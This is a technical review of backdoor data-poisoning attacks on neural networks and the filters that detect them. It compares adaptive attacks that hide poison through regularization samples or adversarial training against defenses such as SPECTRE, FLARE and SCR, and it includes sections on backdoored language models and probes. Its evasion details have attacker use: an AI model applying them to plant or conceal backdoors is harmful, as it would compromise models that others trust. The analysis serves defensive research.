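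SPECTRE probably failed against Adaptive-Patch for a different reason, which is that it selected the wrong class. It also deletes 225 images, but only from the class it identifies as the target. Deleting that many images at random from the right class would have removed six or seven poisoned images per run, yet SPECTRE removed none in three runs. It might have found some of the poison if it had been given the target class, so these figures don't show how well its outlier score would rank the images in that class.

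### What made the difference

Adaptive-Patch uses different triggers from BadNet, the existing patch attack, so its triggers alone might have made it harder to detect. Qi and colleagues checked this by running an attack with Adaptive-Patch's triggers but no regularization samples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison from this attack, and SCAn removed 92.0%. Spectral Signatures removed 62.7%, compared with 10.0% when the attack was Adaptive-Patch. Most of the improvement in evading detection therefore came from the regularization samples.

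Adding regularization samples to M-Way, the attack that uses several separate pixels as triggers, lowered its success rate from 87.7% to 73.8% before any filtering. But after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the original attack succeeded 2.4% of the time and the adapted one 62.5%.

The adaptive attacks alter more images in total than most of the attacks they were compared with, but this doesn't explain their success either. When each of the six existing attacks altered 300 images, the same total as in Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poison.

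Like the adaptive attacks, TaCT includes triggered images with correct labels, yet SPECTRE found all of its poison. When Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the four weakened patches from Adaptive-Patch and twice as many correctly labeled images as mislabeled ones, SPECTRE still removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of the poison. This may be because TaCT relabels triggered images only if they come from one source class, so the network can learn to output the target label whenever it detects both the trigger and the source class. The adaptive attacks choose at random which triggered images get the target label, so the network has no such rule to learn.

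### Other datasets and networks

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Imagenette (larger photographs). They also trained two other kinds of network, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The last four columns give the percentage of poisoned samples each filter removed.

| Setting | Attack | Attack success before filtering (%) | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
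|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 82.2 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch | 63.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Imagenette | Adaptive-Blend | 60.8 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imagenette | Adaptive-Patch | 85.7 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | Adaptive-Blend | 74.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | Adaptive-Patch | 63.6 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Adaptive-Blend | 72.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
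| MobileNet-V2 | Adaptive-Patch | 96.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the zeros are weak evidence about the adaptive design, because the same defenses had mostly failed against ordinary attacks too. This applies to SPECTRE on the traffic signs and to Activation Clustering and SCAn on Imagenette. SPECTRE's zeros on Imagenette are stronger evidence, since it had found all the ordinary poison there. When Spectral Signatures filtered Adaptive-Patch on Imagenette, it deleted about 15% of each class and removed 14.9% of the poison, which is no better than random deletion.

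The attacks were least stealthy on the traffic signs and with VGG-16. Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poison in three of those four tests, though on the traffic signs it again deleted many clean images. Qi and colleagues don't report attack success after retraining for any of these settings. With VGG-16, the filter would have left about 61 mislabeled images from Adaptive-Blend and 70 from Adaptive-Patch. In the main experiments, which used a small residual network, attacks that started with 50 mislabeled images worked 18.1% of the time for Adaptive-Blend and 75.1% for Adaptive-Patch. If VGG-16 responds similarly, the filter would have weakened Adaptive-Blend considerably and Adaptive-Patch much less.

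The attacks were also harder to carry out on the larger photographs. The original faint picture was too weak a trigger there, so Qi and colleagues replaced it with a pattern of random noise. For Adaptive-Patch, they made the patches fully opaque and mislabeled 1% of the dataset, compared with 0.3% on CIFAR-10. A person looking through the images would be more likely to notice opaque patches.

### What stealth costs the attacker

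Regularization samples hide the poison by weakening the backdoor, so an attacker has to limit how many to add. Qi and colleagues varied the number of regularization samples in Adaptive-Blend while keeping the 150 mislabeled images, and filtered the data with SPECTRE. All columns except the first are percentages.

| Regularization samples | Attack success before filtering | Poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
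|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| 300 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| 450 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 |

Without a filter, the attacker would do best with no regularization samples. Against SPECTRE, the best number is about 150 to 200, because by then the filter has stopped finding any poison and more samples only weaken the backdoor. An attacker who expects SPECTRE therefore loses 12 to 15 percentage points of attack success. This loss is small compared with the drop from 89.0% to 9.1% for an attacker who leaves the regularization samples out.

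The number of mislabeled images matters too. Adaptive-Blend's success rate rose from 18.1% with 50 mislabeled images to 58.2% with 100 and 76.5% with 150. The ordinary Blend attack needs fewer. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the trigger becoming so common in the data that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the regularization samples. The attacker chooses the number, so this helps a defender only when a backdoor needs that many mislabeled images to work.

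Poisoning fewer images wasn't enough to hide an ordinary attack. When Blend poisoned only 50 images, SPECTRE removed 84.0% of them, and attack success fell to 8.7% after retraining. Weakened and varied triggers weren't enough by themselves either (first row of the table).

The remaining variant kept the regularization samples but used the same full trigger in training and at test time. It worked only 52.1% of the time, close to the share of triggered training images that had the target label. The network seems to have been about as likely to output the target label as the correct one. SPECTRE removed 28.0% of this variant's poison, and the success rate after retraining was 32.5%. So weakening the trigger in training and varying it from image to image made the complete attack's backdoor more reliable and its poison harder to find.

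Qi and colleagues also tested defenses that don't look for separate groups in latent space, and some of these weakened the attacks that had got past the four filters. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% while clean accuracy stayed at 89.2%. It had little effect on Adaptive-Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, and left that attack's success rate at 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model with the help of clean data, reduced the two attacks' success rates to 19.5% and 9.5% respectively, but clean accuracy fell to about 81%.

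STRIP mixes an input with clean images and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. Against Adaptive-Patch, it found only 21.3% of the poison in the training data. It caught 99.9% of the triggered images at test time, when the attacker uses a much stronger trigger. A weaker test-time trigger is harder to detect but makes the attack less reliable. With one choice of weaker triggers, STRIP caught 35.0% of the triggered images and the attack worked 59.7% of the time. In all these tests, STRIP also flagged about 10% of clean images. Researchers have since used Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch to test newer defenses.

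### Attackers who train the model

An attacker who controls training doesn't have to rely on the data to discourage separation, because the training objective can penalize it directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second network, called a discriminator, which sees only the representation H(x) of an input and guesses whether the input carries the trigger. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, while the classifier trains to minimize

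L(f(x), y) − λL_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which uses the attacker's labels for triggered images. In the second, D(H(x)) is the discriminator's prediction, B(x) is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and L_D is the discriminator's loss. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls as the discriminator's loss rises. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If training succeeds completely, the representations of clean and triggered inputs have the same distribution, so no filter that uses only those representations can tell them apart.

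Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and relabeled them, then trained two kinds of network on each dataset. With ordinary training, Spectral Signatures left at most 2.4% of the poison, and the backdoor worked at most 1.5% of the time after retraining. When the filter used representations from a network trained against the discriminator, it left between 46.9% and 68.5% of the poison, and the backdoor worked between 89.9% and 97.3% of the time. For Activation Clustering, they assumed that the defender would always delete the cluster with the larger share of poison. The backdoor's success rate after retraining still rose from at most 1.9% to between 74.3% and 96.2%.

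The two conditions used the same training images and differed only in the network that represented them. A backdoor can therefore work without the separation that the filters need, but this doesn't help an attacker who only supplies data. If the defender trains a new network on this dataset in the ordinary way, the filter finds nearly all the poison. The attack could still work against a defender who downloads someone else's trained network and uses its representations to filter the data.

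Tan and Shokri's results only partly support the claim by Qi and colleagues that attackers who control training have already made poisoned and clean images completely indistinguishable in latent space. Tan and Shokri used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the k-means clusters matched the true groups. The index fell from 0.998 to nearly 0 for one network on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.997 to 0.642 for the same kind of network on the traffic signs. On the traffic signs, Spectral Signatures also deleted clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. The rates would have been about equal if the two groups had overlapped completely. The poisoned images probably had unusually low scores, which is enough to defeat this filter but not every possible one.

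Doan, Lao and Li (2021) replaced the discriminator with a fixed measure of distance. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes their Wasserstein Backdoor as training the model to make the representations of triggered and clean inputs as close as possible in sliced-Wasserstein distance. This distance is computed by projecting both groups onto many random lines, comparing their projected values on each line, and averaging the results. The attacker doesn't need to train a discriminator, but a difference confined to one direction contributes little to this average, especially when the representation has many dimensions. A filter that whitens the data might still find such a difference.

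*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that leaves the model's representations unchanged. The attacker takes a clean model that the customer trusts and alters only its final layer, on the pretext of fine-tuning it. The earlier layers therefore can't learn a strong signal for the trigger. The attacker finds points in the gaps between the target class and other classes in latent space, and retrains the final layer to give those points the target label. At test time, the attacker subtly changes an image so that its representation falls near one of these points. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of 94% to 100% on four image datasets.

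This attack's objective has no term that pushes poisoned and clean representations together. The representations come from a network that never learned the backdoor, so the usual reasons for expecting separation don't apply. The attacker has to keep the earlier layers fixed and choose how to retrain the last one, so someone who only supplies training images couldn't carry out the attack.

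## Measurements made with the poison labels known

When a filter misses poison, either the network represents poisoned and clean examples alike or the filter tested for the wrong difference. Researchers who planted the poison can check which is true by using their labels to fit the best boundary between the two groups. A good boundary shows that the groups differ, but not that a filter would detect the difference, because a defender doesn't have those labels.

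### The support vector machine

In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, an earlier version of their paper on adaptive attacks, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) fitted a support vector machine to the target class of CIFAR-10 and plotted each image's distance from the boundary. For ordinary attacks, the support vector machine always separated poisoned from clean images when the network had been trained with data augmentation. For adaptive attacks, the poisoned images lay much closer to the boundary and the separation was incomplete.

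The successes are unlikely to be accidental. The network represents each image with only 64 numbers, and the class contains about 5,000 images, so a flat boundary would almost never separate two groups chosen at random. The failures are harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues argued that if a classifier given the labels can't separate the groups, it is unsurprising that filters without them fail. But in the same experiments, SPECTRE removed 95.1% of Adaptive-Blend's poison while deleting 0.3% of the clean images.

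These two results are compatible because a filter can do well even when some overlap between clean and poisoned data prevents complete separation. SPECTRE also scores squared distances, so it can find poison on both sides of the clean group, where a single flat boundary can't cut all of it off. SPECTRE did much worse against the later Adaptive-Blend, which used fewer mislabeled images and a weakened trigger.

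Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove the remaining difference between the two groups.

### What the silhouette scores measure

The later version of the paper gives the adaptive attacks silhouette scores of 0.11 and 0.09, which also depend on the poison labels. An image with a score of 0.11 is on average about 12% farther from the other group than from the rest of its own. With a score of 0.47, the highest among the existing attacks, it is almost 90% farther.

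Poisoned and clean points can have a low silhouette score and still be easy to separate, because the score depends on distance in all directions, including those unrelated to the poison. The artificial class used earlier to compare the filters has a silhouette score of about 0.24, yet a cut halfway along its second axis sorts nearly every point correctly. Stretching the first axis would push the score toward zero without making the groups harder to separate. The adaptive attacks' low scores are therefore good evidence that the groups moved closer together, but weak evidence about how well the best boundary could separate them.

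### What a t-SNE plot can show

Qi and colleagues also published t-SNE plots, in which poisoned and clean images appear closer together for the adaptive attacks. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbors, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that these probabilities stay similar. The poison labels affect only the colors of the points, so a defender without the labels would see the same plot in one color.

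Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are sufficiently well separated. However, clear clusters in a t-SNE plot don't prove that the clusters are well separated in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that for any clustered dataset there are others with the same possible t-SNE plots and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero.

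Adding the same amount to every squared distance between points leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged, so the width of the gap in a plot is a poor measure of the gap in the data. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 9 if they don't, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.004 but doesn't change the plot. This construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so it doesn't show that plots of 64-dimensional representations are wrong.

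Plots can also hide clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the center of two high-dimensional clusters, the clusters disappeared from the plot. They also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers as part of the main group, so a t-SNE plot may not reveal a handful of poisoned examples even when they lie far from the other data.

### A probe that separated every input

*Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the April 2026 study of language models that reason in hidden vectors, makes the strongest claim that a difference always remains. In this training-control attack, the attacker trains the model to give wrong answers when the input contains a trigger such as "cf", then publishes it. The measurements compare triggered and clean inputs given to the finished model, whereas a filter would compare training examples.

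The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a set of true-or-false logic questions. The trigger reverses the answer. With the poison labels known, a linear probe, which scores inputs along a single direction, ranked every triggered input above every clean one (an AUC of 1.0) at all poison fractions from 1% to 10%. It did so even at 1%, or about ten of the 1,000 training examples, where the backdoor worked only 64% of the time.

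Two attempts to hide the backdoor failed to lower the AUC, which remained 1.0. The first penalized the distance between triggered and clean representations during training, which reduced that distance from 25.4 to 1.6. The second trained the model against the probe. The backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time in both cases. The paper reports almost the same distances for both attempts, so they may not be independent evidence. A smaller distance also doesn't necessarily make the two groups harder to separate, because the spread within each group may shrink along with it.

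However, the perfect scores are convincing only if the probe also works on new inputs, and the paper describes no such test. The measurements used about 200 inputs, and this version of GPT-2 represents each with 768 numbers per reasoning step. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random.

For the standard attack, other measurements support a real difference between the triggered and clean groups. Their averages were 14.5 units apart in the backdoored model and 0.2 units apart in a clean one. The probe that had no knowledge of the trigger reached an AUC of 0.985 on the backdoored model but only about 0.5 on the clean one. For the two attempts at hiding, only the labeled probe tested whether the groups remained separable.

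A probe can also pass a test on new inputs without detecting the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) plants backdoors in AI agents by editing individual neurons. Its probes often distinguished triggered from benign contexts on tasks and prompts they hadn't seen. But probes trained on contexts cut off before the trigger appeared still did better than chance, so some of the original probes' success came from the surrounding text.

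### What the proposition proves

The proposition in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* guarantees that a flat boundary separates at least one triggered final-step representation from at least one clean one. It requires only that the attack success rate and the clean accuracy are both above zero. If W is the matrix of the model's output layer, with one row for each possible output, the separating direction is

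v = W_y* − W_ŷ

Here y* is the attacker's answer and ŷ is presumably the correct answer that the model gives to the clean input.

The appendix cited for the proof doesn't contain one, but the argument is short. If h′ is the representation of a triggered input that the model classifies as y*, then the score for y* is higher than the score for ŷ, so v · h′ > 0. If h is the representation of a clean input that the model classifies as ŷ, then the score for ŷ is higher, so v · h < 0. The two points therefore lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

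The result is true but very weak. A flat boundary can separate any two distinct points, and the same argument shows that two clean inputs with different answers can also be separated.

The true-or-false task shows that the proposition implies little about whole groups. Suppose a model represents every question it will answer "true" as +1 and every question it will answer "false" as −1, and a trigger reverses its answer. Suppose also that the backdoor always works and the model is always right without the trigger. The proposition holds because adding the trigger moves a question from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1. But if the correct answer to half the questions is "true", the triggered and untriggered groups both have half their points at +1 and half at −1. Their distributions are identical, so no probe could achieve an AUC above 0.5.

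The paper's abstract claims that any effective backdoor must leave a linearly separable signature, but the proposition doesn't support this for groups of inputs. The body of the paper describes the guarantee more cautiously, as existential, and bases the stronger claim on the measured AUC.

### Separable with labels, hard to find without them

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* also compared several detection methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. For methods that produced a score at each reasoning step, the table gives the result from the best step.

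| Method | What the defender has | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | No known triggered inputs | 0.001 |
| K-means | No known triggered inputs | 0.086 |
| Direction taken from the output layer | No known triggered inputs | 0.472 |
| Activation Clustering | Samples of clean and triggered inputs | 0.978 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Samples of clean and triggered inputs | 0.993 |
| Spectral probe | Samples of clean and triggered inputs | 0.999 |
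| Linear probe | Labels for every input | 1.000 |

Chance is an AUC of 0.5, but the paper describes the first two results as near chance. An AUC of 0.001 means that the triggered inputs were almost always closer to the center than the clean ones, so reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.999. Distance from the center separated the two groups nearly perfectly, but the method failed because it assumed that suspicious inputs lie far from the center.

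Other kinds of poison can be unusual in the opposite direction to the one a defender expects. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text pairs, measured how densely other examples surround each text. For two attacks, the distributions for poisoned and clean pairs differed considerably, but the typical poisoned pair had moved away from the values the filter would treat as suspicious. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues may have defeated Spectral Signatures similarly, since its poison seemed to have unusually low scores.

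The defender may also look for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes trained to identify the language still classified the triggered representations as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender using them to look for French before it appeared in the output would have missed the switch. The representations did contain a signal for the switch, but in directions that those probes did not use.

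How distinct the poison looks also depends on which group the researcher compares it with. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in the deeper layers, triggered harmful prompts moved away from ordinary harmful prompts and toward benign ones. The triggered prompts would therefore look much more distinct in a comparison with harmful prompts than in one with benign prompts.

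All of this is harder in many dimensions. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples with 100 coordinates each, and the clean examples vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Twenty of the examples are poisoned, and the trigger shifts them by 4 along one direction. A defender who knew that direction could remove about 18 of the 20 poisoned examples by deleting the 30 examples farthest along it.

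Without the labels, the defender could look for a direction with unusually high variance. The poison raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to about 1.06, but in a sample of this size, chance alone produces some direction with a variance of about 1.3. A spectral filter would therefore select a direction almost unrelated to the poison. Deleting the 30 examples farthest from the center would remove only one or two poisoned ones, because random variation in the other 99 coordinates obscures the shift. Detection is even harder in real classes, where breeds, backgrounds and camera angles also create large differences.

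### A few confirmed poisoned examples

A defender rarely has labels for all the poison but may have some. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning training data, points out that forensic work, incident response and human inspection turn up confirmed poisoned examples as well as clean ones, and that existing defenses use only one of the two kinds. SAGE starts from a small verified set of both.

In the class with 100 coordinates, five confirmed poisoned examples would help the defender a lot. The defender can estimate the poison's direction by subtracting the average of the class from the average of the five. Random variation makes this estimate inaccurate, but deleting the 30 remaining examples farthest along it would still remove about eight of the 15 other poisoned ones. If someone checked those 30 by hand, the newly confirmed examples would improve the estimate for another round. A few confirmed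 examples would also have shown that the triggered inputs to the 3-billion-parameter model lay near the center.

This works best when the poisoned examples share a direction. Adaptive-Patch uses four triggers, so five confirmed images with the same trigger might be little help in finding images with the other three. Regularization samples cause another problem. They carry the trigger but have correct labels, so they may resemble the confirmed poison only because of the trigger.

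Knowledge of one backdoor might also help a defender find others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that different backdoors in language models use some of the same internal features. Its detector uses ten features from one known backdoor and is trained on labeled prompts to tell triggered from clean ones. It is then used to detect backdoors that weren't in its training data. The training data has equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, but poison in a real dataset is rare. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean examples will flag about ten clean examples for every poisoned one in the data.

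## Experiments with defenses that try to restore separation

Regularization samples hide poison by shrinking the difference between poisoned and clean representations, but they don't always eliminate that difference. Newer defenses try to enlarge it again or detect it in places that older filters didn't check. Some change how the network is trained, some examine every layer instead of one, and some compare each example with trusted images or with an outside model. Detectors such as BARBIE and class subspace orthogonalization evaluate whole models, so they don't identify which training examples to delete.

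### Training that leaves only the trigger to learn

Several of the researchers who designed the adaptive attacks also proposed a defense, confusion training, in *Towards a Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2023). The defender needs control of training and a small set of clean images. While the network trains on the suspect data, the defender keeps adding the clean images with wrong labels that change from one round to the next. The network can then no longer rely on what an image shows, because similar images have contradictory labels. None of the added images contains the trigger, so the network still links the trigger to the target class. After training, the defender flags the suspect examples whose given labels the network still predicts. ASSET, published by Pan and colleagues the same year, also trains the network to behave differently on clean and poisoned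 examples.

In principle, confusion training should work well despite regularization samples. In Adaptive-Blend, half of the triggered images carry the target label and the other half carry labels spread over all ten classes, so the target label is still about ten times as common among them as any other. A network that can't use the content of a picture should therefore output the target class whenever it detects the trigger. But the attack also weakens the trigger during training, and a faint pattern may be hard to learn when many of the labels contradict each other.

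Confusion training also needs the trigger alone to predict the label. An all-to-all attack relabels each triggered image as the next class in the list, so the network has to recognize the image's content to give the attacker's label. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested confusion training on seven such attacks on CIFAR-10, and the method found between 0.4% and 15.5% of the poisoned images.

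### Reading every layer

The four older filters examine one late layer, usually one class at a time. Hou and colleagues found that neither choice works against every attack. Besides all-to-all attacks, they tested untargeted ones, which give each triggered image a random wrong label. Across 14 attacks of these two kinds on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering never found more than 0.7% of the poisoned images.

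They also made t-SNE plots of the representations at each layer. In the all-to-all and untargeted versions of BadNets, poisoned and clean images separated in early and middle layers, but in the all-to-all version the separation faded in deeper layers. For an all-to-all attack that slightly warps each image, most layers showed no visible separation. t-SNE plots are weak evidence, but these suggest why a filter that uses only the last layer can fail even when the backdoor works.

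FLARE, the filter they built in response, combines all the layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its feature maps, the grids of activations that each convolutional filter produces for an image.
2. Rate how ordinary each activation is, using the averages and variances that the network's batch-normalization layers already store. Keep the most unusual value from each map, and join these values from all layers into one long vector per image.
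3. Compress the vectors and cluster the whole dataset at once, without sorting it by label.
4. Check whether most of the images hold together in one large cluster. If they don't, drop the deepest layer and cluster again, because deep layers tend to split the data into its ordinary classes.
5. Divide the data into two clusters and delete the more stable one.

Stability here means the range of densities over which a cluster persists. As the algorithm raises the density required for a cluster, loose groups break up early. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should form a compact group that lasts longer than groups of the more varied clean images.

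FLARE doesn't need clean images or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 95.8% of the poison in every all-to-all attack and at least 80.5% in every untargeted one, while deleting at most 0.3% of the clean images. However, these attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5,000 images, and at that rate one clean-label attack apparently poisoned the entire target class. With that attack, accuracy on ordinary images was 84.2% before filtering and 84.6% afterwards, about what a classifier would get if it never recognized one of the ten classes.

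FLARE's result against Adaptive-Patch is hard to interpret because the test used 5,000 poisoned images. The filter found 92.1% of them and deleted 1.05% of the clean images. But Qi and colleagues used 150 mislabeled images in their version of the attack, and found that it became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000. At 5,000, the attack had probably lost most of its stealth. The filter would also have missed about 395 poisoned images, more than twice as many as the original attack used. Hou and colleagues report only detection rates for this test, so it's unclear whether the backdoor would have survived retraining. The regularization samples left in the data might have suppressed it.

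TED-LaST, a defense by Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), also follows examples through the layers, but it checks inputs to a finished model instead of filtering training data. It needs 200 clean images per class. At each layer, the defender ranks these images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, this rank should stay low throughout. A stop sign with a sticker is close to other stop signs in early layers and to speed-limit signs only in later ones, so its rank changes more. The defender gives more weight to layers in which the predicted class stands out clearly, and fits a separate outlier detector to each class. An earlier version, TED, used one detector for all classes, so it could miss a triggered image that resembled normal variation in an unrelated class.

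Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, 94.0% of the images it flagged under Adaptive-Blend were triggered, and 94.8% under Adaptive-Patch. Judging from their other scores, it caught about 93% and 91% of the triggered images and flagged 5% or 6% of the clean ones. These results look better than they would in a training set because the test used equal numbers of triggered and clean images. With 150 poisoned images among 50,000, TED-LaST would flag about 3,000 clean images at the same rates, and fewer than one flagged image in twenty would be poisoned. The rates may also differ on training data, because both attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

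### Subtracting what clean images can explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use trusted images to remove the harmless variation in a class before looking for the poison. SCR stands for semantic counterfactual residualization. The defender supplies 30 clean images per class and passes them through the network trained on the suspect data. For each suspect example, the defender then finds the weighted average of the clean representations with the same label that comes closest to the example's own representation h:

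h_cf = Σ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

A small penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few images. The residual r = h − h_cf is the part of the representation that the clean images can't explain.

The artificial class from the earlier filter comparison shows why this helps. Its clean examples vary by 10 along the first axis and by 1 along the second, and the trigger shifts poisoned examples by 8 along the second. Thirty clean examples cover most of the ordinary range on both axes, so a typical clean point is close to some weighted average of them and has a residual near zero. A typical poisoned point keeps a residual of about 6 along the second axis. The large variation along the first axis, which caused errors in k-means and Spectral Signatures, mostly disappears from the residuals without any whitening.

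Real representations have far more dimensions than 30 images can cover, so clean examples also leave sizable residuals. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two round Gaussian groups, one centered at zero and the other at a fitted point u. A class is suspect if its u is much longer than the median across all classes. The defender scores each example in that class by its residual along u and deletes those that score higher than expected for trusted images.

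The tests support both parts of the design. The elimination rate on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fell from 99.8% to 44.4% when the average of the clean images replaced the individual reconstruction. It fell to 25.5% when the filter scored examples by the length of the residual instead of its direction.

### Adaptive-Blend in a common test

Yang and colleagues also ran other filters on Adaptive-Blend. The table gives the percentage of the poison each filter found, followed by the percentage of clean images it flagged, both averaged over ten runs. AGPD is a filter based on the geometry of activation gradients.

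| Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 0.0 / 5.6 | 98.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 3.9 |
| FLARE | 1.0 / 9.9 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| SPECTRE | 83.4 / 0.2 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 56.0 / 0.1 |
| AGPD | 97.0 / 0.2 | 94.2 / 1.1 | 97.7 / 33.4 |
| SCR | 98.6 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 0.6 | 98.7 / 0.3 |

SCR did best, leaving only about seven poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but it faced an easier version of Adaptive-Blend than the original. Yang and colleagues included only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time without a filter, and the original worked 76.5% of the time. They poisoned 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, instead of 150. This seems to matter a lot, since SPECTRE found 83.4% of the poison here and 6.9% in the original test. Part of that gain must come from SPECTRE being told the target class and the number of poisoned images.

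The poison was even more concentrated in the other two datasets, which have only 500 images per class. It made up about half of the target class on CIFAR-100 and more than a third on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 3% in the original attack. A group this large gives SCR plenty of examples for estimating the shared shift. It can also mislead a filter that assumes a clean majority. SPECTRE's figures for CIFAR-100 imply that it deleted about 500 of the roughly 1,000 images in the target class, of which only 86 were poisoned. Deleting half of the class at random would have removed about 250 poisoned images.

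If SCR filtered only the target class, it also deleted a large share of that class's clean images, despite its low sacrifice rates. Its 3.6% rate on CIFAR-10 would mean that it deleted more than a third of them. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it would have deleted about 300 of the class's 500 clean images. The threshold should flag about 1% of clean images, but the filter fits the direction u to the same examples it scores, which inflates their scores. When Yang and colleagues applied the filter to every class, it flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images.

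The damage after retraining was smaller than this suggests. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after perfect removal of the poison, and attack success was below 1%. SCR also deleted nothing from datasets without poison. The number of trusted images needed may be a greater obstacle. Thirty per class is only 300 for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, in both cases equal to 6% of the training set's size.

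The low scores of the rival filters also deserve some caution. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE found nearly all of the ISSBA poison at every rate from 2% to 10% of CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues tested it at 5%, FLARE found only 0.9% of the poison and flagged half of the clean images. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the implementation or the settings, so FLARE's near-zero scores in the table don't prove that Adaptive-Blend defeats it. Confusion training is also inconsistent outside this attack. It found none of the poison from BPP, which reduces the number of colors in an image, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but found 99.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

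Results for Adaptive-Patch vary just as much between laboratories. In tests by Qi and colleagues, STRIP caught 99.9% of the triggered images at test time, while the scores reported by Mo and colleagues imply that it caught about 1%. Mo and colleagues may have used a weaker trigger at test time or a stricter threshold. Either way, a defense's success against Adaptive-Patch is hard to interpret without knowing the strength of the trigger and the number of poisoned images.

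### Removing the backdoor without a perfect filter

Two further defenses change how the network learns from its training examples instead of trying to find every poisoned one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without having been trained on the suspect dataset. If it assigns a very low probability to the label "speed limit" for a picture labeled that way, someone may have changed the label.

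Clean-label poison passes this check, so the defense adds another. The suspect network usually becomes confident about clean-label poison early in training, because the trigger makes the label easy to predict. For each image x with label y, the defender computes −log p(y | x) once with CLIP and once with the suspect network after five passes over the data. This score is high when a model assigns the label a low probability. The defense treats an image as triggered if its CLIP score is among the highest (the top 10% for CIFAR-10, for example) or its score from the suspect network is in the bottom 10%.

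The defender then fine-tunes the network on the images that look clean, about 70% of the data. The defender also trains it to stop giving the triggered images their current labels, using CLIP's predictions as a guide to the correct ones. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%. The tests used Adaptive-Blend's methods only in an experiment with informed attackers, described below, which used a different trigger.

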